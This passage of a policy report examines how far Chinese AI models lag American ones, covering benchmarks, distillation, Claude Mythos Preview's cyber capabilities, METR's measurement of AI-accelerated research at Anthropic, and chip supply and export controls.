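Some of the disagreement arises because some sources measure the gap in percentages and others in months. According to Tech Jacks Solutions, Stanford's 2026 AI Index concluded that the performance gap had "effectively closed", with American and Chinese models trading first place several times. The Index compared scores and did not estimate a delay. Two models can differ by three points on a nearly solved test, as in CAISI's mathematics results, and by more than thirty on a harder one.

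Companies also tune models to popular benchmarks, or publish only their most favorable results. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* argues that Chinese laboratories approach benchmarks differently because they need the attention, which makes their models look a bit closer to American ones than they are. This would explain why the lag grows when testers use private questions.

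Unreleased models distort the count in the other direction. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, four months before releasing it. The lag at the end of 2025 would be more than a year, instead of eight and a half months, if it were measured from the announcement. A commenter on the forum post *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models* made the same point about Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had Mythos internally in February 2026, two months before announcing it, while Moonshot probably released Kimi K2.6 within a couple of weeks of finishing it. The commenter put the true gap at about six months, while a comparison of public models had suggested less than two. Internal models are the ones that matter for an intelligence explosion, because labs use them to do the research.

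Comparing open models with closed ones can also mislead, because it leaves out closed Chinese models. Alibaba, for example, long kept its largest models closed.

The lag also varies by field. In hacking, the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the best open models four to seven months behind the frontier in mid-2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The four-month estimate comes from 70 short tasks, and the seven-month estimate from simulated networks where a model must carry out a whole attack. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it tested models on fewer networks than short tasks.

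Price also matters, because it limits how many copies of a model a country can run. CAISI found V4 cheaper than the nearest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks. Huxiu reported that by December the American GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57 at about $1 a task, while the Chinese GLM-5.4 scored 42 at about $5.

### Published ideas, open weights, hiring and theft

Chinese companies have stayed this close with far fewer chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that since 2022, about 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Chinese models are still behind despite the country's plentiful electricity, though not by years.

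Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines how companies with a tenth of their rivals' compute can compete. One way is to copy them. A small team of academics nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months. After OpenAI released the first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, several companies built their own within months, sometimes with several times less training compute.

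Public research helps both American and Chinese developers. Moonshot's Kimi K3 uses a design related to one that academics introduced in late 2024, and Interconnects identifies similar designs in models from Alibaba and Nvidia. Moonshot says its changes in design, data and training made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as its predecessor.

Even a company that understood a rival's method on the day of release would still need perhaps three months to train a new model, and the rival would keep improving its own models in the meantime. That may be why the lag has rarely fallen below three or four months. Copying alone cannot put a follower ahead, and American companies can also read Chinese papers and download Chinese models.

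Open weights spread progress inside China too, since each company can study and build on the others' best work. In 2026, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax each had the leading Chinese model at some point. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three American champions with dozens of strong Chinese developers. A setback at one Chinese developer would have little effect on China's lag behind the United States.

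Hiring probably helps the United States more than China. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for prices. Most Chinese researchers who go to American institutions stay there, but even a few who move to China can bring an important method with them.

Theft is the hardest channel to measure. In 2024, American prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, with copying confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centers while secretly working with Chinese companies. Those files could help someone build a computing cluster, but they did not contain a finished model. If a Chinese company released a model based on stolen weights, it would probably match an American model almost at once, and there is no sign of that in the steady lag. But if a government used stolen weights in secret, benchmark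 rankings would not show it.

### How much distillation explains

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling its Claude models. According to Anthropic's figures, quoted by Interconnects, the companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. In July, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's technology for Kimi K3, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

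The amounts are large enough to matter for two of the three companies. Lambert estimates that the MiniMax and Moonshot exchanges came to between 150 and 400 billion tokens. He used about 20 billion tokens for a comparable stage of training an American open model. He thinks DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have had a negligible effect, so distillation from Claude can hardly explain V4.

Epoch AI weakly guesses that distillation can cut the compute a follower needs several times over, but not tenfold. Amodei's estimate that better methods cut costs fourfold a year can be used to roughly convert this saving into time. At that rate, a twofold saving equals six months of progress in methods, and a threefold saving equals nine and a half. The actual time saved is less because frontier companies also keep adding compute. Even so, a saving of that size across all skills would account for much of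 China's ability to keep up.

Several people who know the techniques doubt that distillation's effect is so large. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) accepts that a stronger model's outputs help a model begin learning to reason, but denies that they are the main source of Chinese progress. Lambert's best argument is that the latest models learn much of their skill by reinforcement learning, in which the model being trained has to learn from its own attempts, so another company's outputs can't replace them.

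Kimi K3 strengthened the doubters' case. Arena's chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, told The Information that Chinese laboratories "might actually just be really good at developing models". The release dates support him, since Fable 5 came out in June and K3 in mid-July. That gave Moonshot about five weeks to use Fable's outputs, enough for at most the last stages of training a model that large.

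The Decoder, however, suggests that K3's poor results in hacking are a sign that its developer copied answers from American models. The public versions of those models have safeguards against hacking requests, so a company that copied their answers would collect few good examples of hacking. This evidence is suggestive at most, because a company short of chips might be weak at hacking for other reasons.

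A White House memorandum of April 2026 also said that distilled models do well on selected benchmarks but don't match the full performance of the originals. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied that this was no longer consistently true, citing the hacking skill of Zhipu's GLM 5.1.

Cutting off distillation would be the best test of how much it narrows the gap between American and Chinese models. The gap did widen in the autumn of 2026, during an American crackdown on distillation. But export controls were also limiting China's chip supply, and American companies were releasing models unusually fast, so nobody can yet say how much of the change came from the crackdown.

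### Whether these channels would close

Kokotajlo's argument that leaks would stop once AI systems did the research applies to nearly all of these channels. A rival could learn little by hiring the leader's staff, and the leader would have no reason to publish. The leader could also, as Epoch AI points out, keep its strongest models for itself or a few chosen customers, which would end distillation from them. It could run more of the best AI systems as researchers than its rivals, and so widen the capability gap even if the ratio of compute stayed the same.

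On this view, the steady lag since 2023 is a poor guide to the future, because it depends on channels the leader could close.

Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* replies that restricting the best American models would be only a temporary setback. It would hurt independent Chinese laboratories more than large companies with their own data, such as Xiaomi and ByteDance. Chinese companies would also have their own capable AI researchers and would know from the leader's results what was possible.

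Automating AI research would also make theft more rewarding. Today a spy who steals a model lacks the people who know how to improve it. Once models can do that work, a stolen copy of the weights could do most of the research staff's job. Spies would have fewer insiders to recruit, but a single theft could undo the whole lead in software.

Commercial pressure may also reopen a closed channel. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April 2026 and put a model of the same class, Fable 5, on general sale in June. At the 2026 pace of progress, a two-month delay is well within the usual lag. But if software doubled every month, as in the earlier two-country example, it would improve fourfold during two months of secrecy. Whether the channels close therefore matters most in a fast explosion, where a setback of a few months could last for the whole contest.

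### Claude Mythos Preview

Claude Mythos Preview is the clearest recent case of one side holding an important capability for months. Anthropic announced it in April 2026 but gave it only to selected organizations because of its hacking ability. These organizations used it to find and fix flaws in their own software under a program called Project Glasswing. In tests by UK AISI, Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released the same month, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking skill since AISI began testing in 2023.

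A model's jump ahead of the trend is different from its lead over Chinese models, which usually trail the trend by four to seven months. Suppose Mythos arrived seven months before the earlier trend would have produced a model as good at hacking, which would have been around November 2026. A Chinese developer that stayed four to seven months behind that trend would match Mythos between March and June 2027, about a year after Anthropic.

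Some people expected rivals to catch up sooner. In June, AISI official Andrew Strait said that open models might be only five to seven months behind. *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that open models could soon have skills similar to Mythos's.

The best evidence on when rivals approached American capabilities comes from a joint test of the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July, reported in UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One part gave models 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. The strongest models turned an average of 20 of them into attacks that could run any code on the target, the most serious outcome, while K3 did so with none.

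In the other part, models attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. The attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. The strongest American models completed an average of 28.5 steps, and K3 completed an average of 17. K3 finished the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the best models finished it in six or seven out of ten.

The American lead in building serious exploits therefore lasted at least three months from the announcement of Mythos, and at least five months if Anthropic had the model in February. The lead was more America's than Anthropic's, since OpenAI made a similar jump in the same month.

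The gap's strategic effect is much harder to find. AISI describes the lag as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can fix their systems before anyone can download a model with similar skills. This benefit is real but defensive. No public evidence shows that the United States used Mythos to disable a rival's networks or win a concession from Beijing, although a secret operation would leave little public evidence.

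China did not visibly change course. In July, while its companies still trailed in these tests, Xi Jinping publicly committed the country to open-source AI. Interconnects takes this as a sign that Beijing saw no serious danger in current models, and Lambert thinks that even an open release of Mythos would have done relatively minor harm. The tests don't settle how dangerous the models are, because the simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

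Using the lead for defense also limits its value for attack. Once a company fixes a flaw that Mythos found in widely used software, American intelligence agencies can no longer exploit the flaw against anyone who installs the update, including users in China.

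## Measured speed-up of AI research inside companies

American models pulled further ahead in late 2026, possibly in part because AI had begun to speed up the research behind them. The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic, which let METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, study its internal records. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

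### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Between 12 August and 29 October, METR's researchers put in the equivalent of two and a half full-time jobs at Anthropic. They held about 15 interviews and studied data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The scores included those of unreleased models, which METR did not try itself.

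The public part of the case depends mostly on one composite score, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before. The 95% confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8, but Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about task difficulty give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of those assumptions fit the data about equally well. METR's team also considered confidential evidence, and most members settled on about 2, though they said that 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them.

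The true figure may be lower. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Anthropic's progress was also fairly slow before late 2025, which makes the later increase look larger. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview, with no lasting change of pace, could explain the data from public models alone. The unreleased models are the main evidence against that explanation. A forum user who redrew the graph in *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep fitted quite well. Some acceleration is therefore likely, but its size is very uncertain.

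Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of the bottlenecks that might slow it. Anthropic said this information could help other developers go faster. Bot Mutiny adds that METR took no payment, but that one team member received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during the period. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

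### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, though it thought factors other than AI had played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share, and one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now try far more.

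Cotra (2026) notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for the 80% figure. Readers can therefore hardly check what caused the acceleration, though they can check the acceleration itself to some extent.

Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that AI's share of the acceleration is below 50%. Researchers who produce more ideas need more chips to test them, so a company with better AI has a strong incentive to expand its research compute. Tadepalli models software progress as proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45. If both inputs rise by the same factor, labor accounts for 55% of the gain, which reduces METR's 80% figure to 44%.

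If a company buys more chips because of AI, whether to credit AI with the results is partly a bookkeeping question, but the answer matters for a state that is short of chips or power. By Tadepalli's formula, a company with equally good AI but no additional research compute would have sped up only about 1.4 times, instead of twofold.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Daniel Kokotajlo, accepted METR's figures as stated and calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) that AI alone was making progress about 1.7 times as fast. All its forecasters now expect AI to become more useful to a company than a team of the best human researchers in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows development. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over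 the next year. But METR reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training.

### Anthropic's automation figures and its threshold

In a securities filing that Infobae reported in October 2026, Anthropic said that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Engineers increasingly direct and review the code instead of writing it line by line. In the third quarter, each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day as in 2024.

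In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. The use of ratings by Anthropic's own models weakens the estimate, because models tend to favor their own work. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027, but half a year of data is a weak basis for such a forecast.

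Under Anthropic's safety policy, the company meets the threshold for dramatic acceleration when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause. In August, Anthropic reported publicly that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. In a private version of the report, it gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. According to Brinsa, METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that the company's models of 15 July had already crossed the threshold.

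In early November, Anthropic said in a filing that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it amended the filing to say it had met the threshold, basing this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The announcement is therefore partly a forecast and does not independently confirm METR's measurement. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thought, based on the observed evidence, that the company had already crossed the threshold.

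### More work and faster progress

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Cotra explains how a 12-fold gain in people's work is compatible with a twofold gain in the pace of progress.

Models improve through better software and more training compute. If software normally provides half to two thirds of the improvement and training compute keeps growing at the same rate, doubling the total pace requires software to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Better software takes both labor and experiments. If the two matter equally and the compute for experiments does not change, tripling the pace of software progress requires nine times as much labor. Cotra puts the required increase in labor at four to nine times, allowing for uncertainty about the size of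 the acceleration and AI's share of it. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the requirement to perhaps ten times.

Thomas Kwa (2026), also of METR, estimated the speed-up from the amount of code merged at Anthropic, where contributors merged eight times as much a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI helps with nothing else, their total output rises by a factor of the square root of eight, or about 2.8. Adjusting for AI's tendency to write longer code would lower that to about two. People also use AI to write things they wouldn't have written by hand, such as a diagram of the tasks in a project. Kwa's central estimate is a factor of about 2.5.

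Applying the same square-root rule to the later 45-fold figure gives a 6.7-fold gain in output, which falls within Cotra's range. But the rule assumes that each line of code is worth as much as before, which seems less likely the more code each engineer produces.

METR's best-known productivity study is a good reason to distrust self-reports. In this early 2025 trial, 16 experienced programmers worked on open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each of 246 tasks. They took about 19% longer with AI, yet believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) found that AI agents working alone on tasks from the trial often produced code that passed automated tests but very rarely code that passed a manual review.

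Those results no longer describe current tools. Kwa reports that METR could not measure the later speed-up in a randomized trial because developers so strongly preferred to work with AI. Kwa also reports that people in a later survey estimated their gain at around twofold. In that survey, METR (2026) asked separately about speed and value, since AI can speed up tasks that were hardly worth doing. The finding that people misjudge their own speed is still a reason to doubt Anthropic's polls. In May 2026, METR (2026) criticized the company's earlier staff survey for its small sample and its framing.

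The polls also allow a rough test of whether the acceleration can sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues' threshold was a 15% gain in research productivity per point on the capabilities index. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in March 2026 and a 12-fold gain in October. The models gained about 17 points between the two surveys, assuming the recent rate of about 29 points a year on Anthropic's index, which dprkay read from METR's graph. Reported productivity therefore rose about 7% per point, less than half the threshold. The two surveys asked different questions, so this is only weak evidence that AI research had not yet reached the threshold.

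### Time horizons

A model's *time horizon* is the length of task it completes half the time, where length is how long the task takes skilled people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure. To find a model's horizon, METR times people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and has the model attempt the same tasks. A model with a two-hour horizon may need only minutes for a task that takes people two hours, but it fails half of such tasks.

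Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that horizons now double about every 3.6 months, which is a tenfold increase each year. The best horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. On this trend, the best models of a country six months behind would have a horizon of about eight and a half hours.

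The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the exact horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. A systematic error in the human completion times could make the horizons themselves 2.3 times too long or too short. Equal numbers of doublings also do not always represent equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, writes that going from three minutes to 30 minutes is much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

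AI agents perform much less impressively on companies' own work than on benchmarks. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help. That implies a horizon of only a few hours, compared with METR's estimate of 27 hours. The agents also failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs finished models. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the task lengths at which models succeed 80% of the time. The lengths extrapolated from benchmarks were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's.

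### Research without an answer key

Much of the measured progress is in fields where a computer can check the answer. Epoch AI found that progress accelerated on three of four capability measures, and those three focus on programming and mathematics. A decision about which experiment to run next is harder to check, because its value may take months to appear.

For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own research and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of employees. No model met that standard on any task, although two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analyzing a data center. In research, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. GPT-6.2 Astra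 averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, though the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's capabilities index.

When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff similarly found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

These failures are consistent with a doubled pace, since people can choose the experiments while AI builds and runs them. OpenAI describes its own research this way. In September it reported having an automated "research intern" that could do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still set priorities and judged results (*Research acceleration*, 2026). It expected overall progress to rise more slowly than its counts of code and experiments. But the kind of software-driven intelligence explosion in the growth models requires AI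 to do nearly all the research, including the judgment it now lacks. A country with many good human researchers therefore still has an advantage that more copies of today's models could not replace.

### What rival governments can see

Public rankings can understate a state's lead because they leave out models that a company still uses only internally, as the cases of o3 and Claude Mythos Preview showed. METR's data included several such models from Anthropic.

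Unreleased models are not always far ahead of public ones. dprkay noticed that two of the unreleased models on METR's graph scored only 1.6 to 1.7 points above public models with the same dates, a lead of about three weeks. Computing power may matter more than the scores, because a company can run far more copies of its own models than an outside customer can afford.

A rival government would struggle to tell when an explosion had begun. Even with eleven weeks of access, METR could not rule out a speed-up as low as 1.3 times or as high as three times, and it published its estimate a year after the acceleration apparently started. In the earlier example of two countries six months apart, the trailing country had about three months to react before the leader's software was ten times better. Foreign intelligence services might learn more than METR could publish. Without their help, a government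 would have to rely on model releases, company statements and construction at data centers.

The figures in this section cover only American companies, so they don't show how fast research at DeepSeek, Moonshot or Alibaba is accelerating, or how much of it AI does. China can at least read American companies' securities filings and research reports.

Their released models provide an indirect test. If the Chinese frontier was seven months behind in October 2025 and kept its old pace, while the whole American frontier moved twice as fast from then on, the lag would have grown to about eight months by July 2026 and ten and a half by December. In July, Kimi K3 fell on the existing trend line for Chinese models, which suggests no acceleration. Yet Lambert put the lag that month at only three to five months, and even Ahmed, in his November warning, put it at nine months at most. On those estimates,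 either Chinese developers also sped up or the American frontier as a whole accelerated less than Anthropic did. METR's figure of 1.4 for all developers makes the second explanation plausible.

Even if Chinese releases clearly accelerated, that would not show that Chinese AI was doing the research, since distillation, published methods or more chips could produce the same scores.

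## Chip supply by country

According to Epoch AI, China's share of the world's AI compute since 2022 is about 10%, including the chips it makes itself, compared with 72% for the United States. Supporters of export controls think this sevenfold difference could turn a short lead into a lasting one.

### How analysts count compute

AI chips vary so much in speed that the number of chips is a poor measure of total computing capacity. Analysts therefore convert them into *H100-equivalents* by dividing each chip's peak rate of 8-bit calculations by that of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Huawei's Ascend 950 calculates about half as fast as an H100, so a million of them count as roughly 500,000 H100-equivalents.

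The unit does not account for memory, the links between chips or software quality, so on the whole it probably overstates the performance of Chinese chips. According to Epoch AI, Huawei sent engineers to help DeepSeek train a model on Ascend chips, but they could not complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia.

Most estimates of chip supply start from sales. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* describes how its researchers combine earnings reports, company disclosures and analysts' estimates. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but companies take time to install the chips they buy. About 16 million were running by then if installation takes three months, and only about 12 million if it takes six. Bookkeeping mistakes can also be large. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records a correction in April 2026 that removed about one million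 H100-equivalents, which was 5% of the world total and about half of what China had.

Customs records show where chips went, but they miss many chips that cross borders inside other products. AEI's *How does semiconductor trade work* calculates that recorded chip imports and domestic production account for only half of the chips of all kinds that the United States uses. Two countries' records of the same trade can also differ. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Juniewicz suggests smuggling as an explanation in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*.

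Satellite images provide a separate check because they show the cooling equipment at large data centers. Analysts can use this to estimate how much power a site uses and so how many chips it could run. The images do not show which chips are inside, and analysts can miss whole sites. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its count of Chinese clusters as a minimum because coverage is limited and China reveals little about its computing infrastructure.

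ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* compares two estimates of China's total computing power. Adding up chip shipments, smuggled chips, domestic production and rented Western computing gives about 2.7 million H100-equivalents. Working backward from the computing that Chinese AI services seem to need gives 2.8 million, but that method involves much more guesswork, so the close match may be a coincidence.

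### Location, ownership and use

A chip can be in Malaysia, belong to a company in Singapore and run a Chinese company's model. Its location matters most in a crisis, because the host government could seize the data center or shut it down. According to *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), almost three quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States as of May 2025. The European Union had less than 5% of high-performance AI compute.

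Ownership is also concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. They rent much of it out, and OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers used in December 2025.

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use | 90% range |
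|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

The five developers' medians add up to about 6.1 million, or 38% of the 16 million probably running at the time. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) also estimates that their share is probably under half. Much of the rest runs systems that recommend posts and ads, smaller companies' models, and AI for images or biology.

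National shares can therefore mislead. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had about two million H100-equivalents on its own territory at the end of 2025, slightly more than OpenAI used. If the Chinese government had pooled all of them, it could have run a project as large as any in the United States, as long as American companies kept their chips separate. In practice, dozens of Chinese developers split the country's compute. OpenAI's compute had been quadrupling each year, so even a pooled Chinese project would probably have fallen well behind by the end of 2026.

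### Lithography, yield and memory

Huawei designs China's leading AI chips, and the Chinese company SMIC now manufactures most of them. SMIC is limited mainly by its lithography, the printing of circuit patterns onto silicon with light. Export controls keep the most advanced machines, which only ASML makes, out of China. SMIC therefore uses older machines and prints the finest patterns in several passes, which is slower and riskier. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimeter, compared with about 224 million for TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips. Epoch AI doubts that China will have its own advanced lithography machines before 2030.

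SMIC also has to throw away more of what it makes. *Yield* is the share of chips that work. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, cite reported yields below 50% at SMIC and around 90% at TSMC for comparable chips. If defects are spread evenly over the silicon, yield falls exponentially as each piece gets larger:

yield = e^(−defects per unit of area × area)

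Huawei responded by making the pieces smaller. The Ascend 910C, its best chip of 2025, contains two pieces of about 665 square millimeters each, while the newer Ascend 950 has two of about 400. If 40% of the larger pieces worked, then by the formula 58% of the smaller ones would, though each chip would have less computing power.

The tightest limit on supply is currently *high-bandwidth memory*, stacks of memory that sit beside the processor and feed it data. The United States restricted sales of this memory to China in December 2024. By then, Chinese companies had stockpiled more than ten million stacks, which Epoch AI expects them to use up in 2026. Epoch AI also estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips that year, using memory from several sources.

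| Source of memory | Huawei chips in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Foreign stockpile and memory smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Chinese high-bandwidth memory | 240,000 |
| Newly smuggled high-bandwidth memory | 80,000 |

### Huawei and Nvidia to 2030

Huawei's 1.5 million chips have about as much computing power as 880,000 Nvidia H100s. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce 5.9 million chips, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Nvidia would make about four times as many chips as Huawei, each almost seven times as powerful on average, so the total computing power of Huawei's chips would be less than 4% of Nvidia's. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's ranges, it would be 6%.

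Both countries have other suppliers. Cambricon, Alibaba and others design AI chips in China, as Google does in the United States. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom shipped Google-designed chips equivalent to two million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, more than twice Huawei's output for the year.

The same page reports that the computing power of AI chips sold worldwide grows about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, a company with 1/26 of Nvidia's output is about three and a half years behind. China is therefore years behind in producing AI computing power, although its models are only months behind.

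Epoch AI projects that if Huawei had to rely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory, it would make about one million H100-equivalents in 2028, while Nvidia would make nearly 100 million. China's memory shortage should ease by then, reducing Nvidia's advantage in usable memory from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold. But Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory would grow from 2.7-fold to ninefold, so its overall advantage, the product of the two, would fall only from about 200-fold to about 100-fold. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as Chinese factories supplied, it would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's output.

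Under an optimistic assumption about Chinese memory production, Huawei would produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. That would be less than a fifth of Nvidia's projected output in 2028, but 14 to 20 times Huawei's output in 2026. Epoch AI calls this a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and its forecasts also depend on both companies keeping to their published plans. Measured by memory speed, which often limits how fast a finished model runs, Huawei's output in 2028 would be 3.2% of Nvidia's instead of 1%.

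More electricity would help China run weak chips, but it would not give SMIC better machines or more memory. Chip supply can also limit the leading country. CNAS's *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026) found that chip production had become a binding constraint on how fast companies could add AI compute.

### Smuggling, licensed sales and rented chips

China gets many of its chips through smuggling, which production figures do not capture. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled in by the end of 2025, about a third of China's total, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

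Epoch AI estimated this figure in two ways. The first starts from indictments and press investigations, which allege that smugglers diverted almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, though courts have not yet ruled on most of the allegations. Adjusting for false reports and undetected cases gives a median estimate of about 530,000. The second multiplies the number of dealers in China by their likely sales, which gives about 700,000. The greatest uncertainty is the share of smuggling that investigators have detected, which could be anywhere from 10 to 80%.

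Legal sales could matter more than smuggling. In December 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would let Nvidia sell China the H200, which calculates about as fast as the H100 but has faster memory. McGuire estimates in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that if Nvidia sold China three million H200s in 2026, China would gain more compute that year than its own factories could make in any year before 2028 or 2029. Those chips would provide about three million H100-equivalents, which is more than all the compute China had at the end of 2025.

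American licensing policy allows such sales only if the exporter shows that they will not reduce the chip supply to American customers, according to Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation*. The think tank IFP points out that the rule gives no method for checking this. The condition is hard to meet when American companies cannot get enough chips. The licenses still existed in early December 2026, when Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* discussed withdrawing them as one way to tighten the controls.

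The number of H200s that reach China depends on Beijing as well as Washington. When Washington again allowed sales of the weaker H20 chip in July 2025, China restricted imports of it. McGuire thinks this was almost certainly a bargaining tactic to obtain better chips, while Rhodium Group describes Beijing as trying to do without American chips to build up its own industry. By September 2026, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan*, Chinese regulators were considering whether to stop companies such as Huawei and Alibaba from having advanced chips made abroad.

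Chinese companies can also rent American chips in other countries. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates the amount at between 670,000 and nine million H100-equivalents. The wide range reflects how little people outside the cloud companies know about these rentals. ChinaTalk argues that the US government can't enforce its own rules unless it makes cloud companies identify their customers.

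The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office, began to close this gap in November 2026. It said it aimed to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around limits on shipping chips to China. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters have needed a license since 19 November to supply advanced chips to data centers that provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China. The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American companies. The rule is too recent for anyone to know how well it works.

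### Do controls speed up Chinese self-sufficiency?

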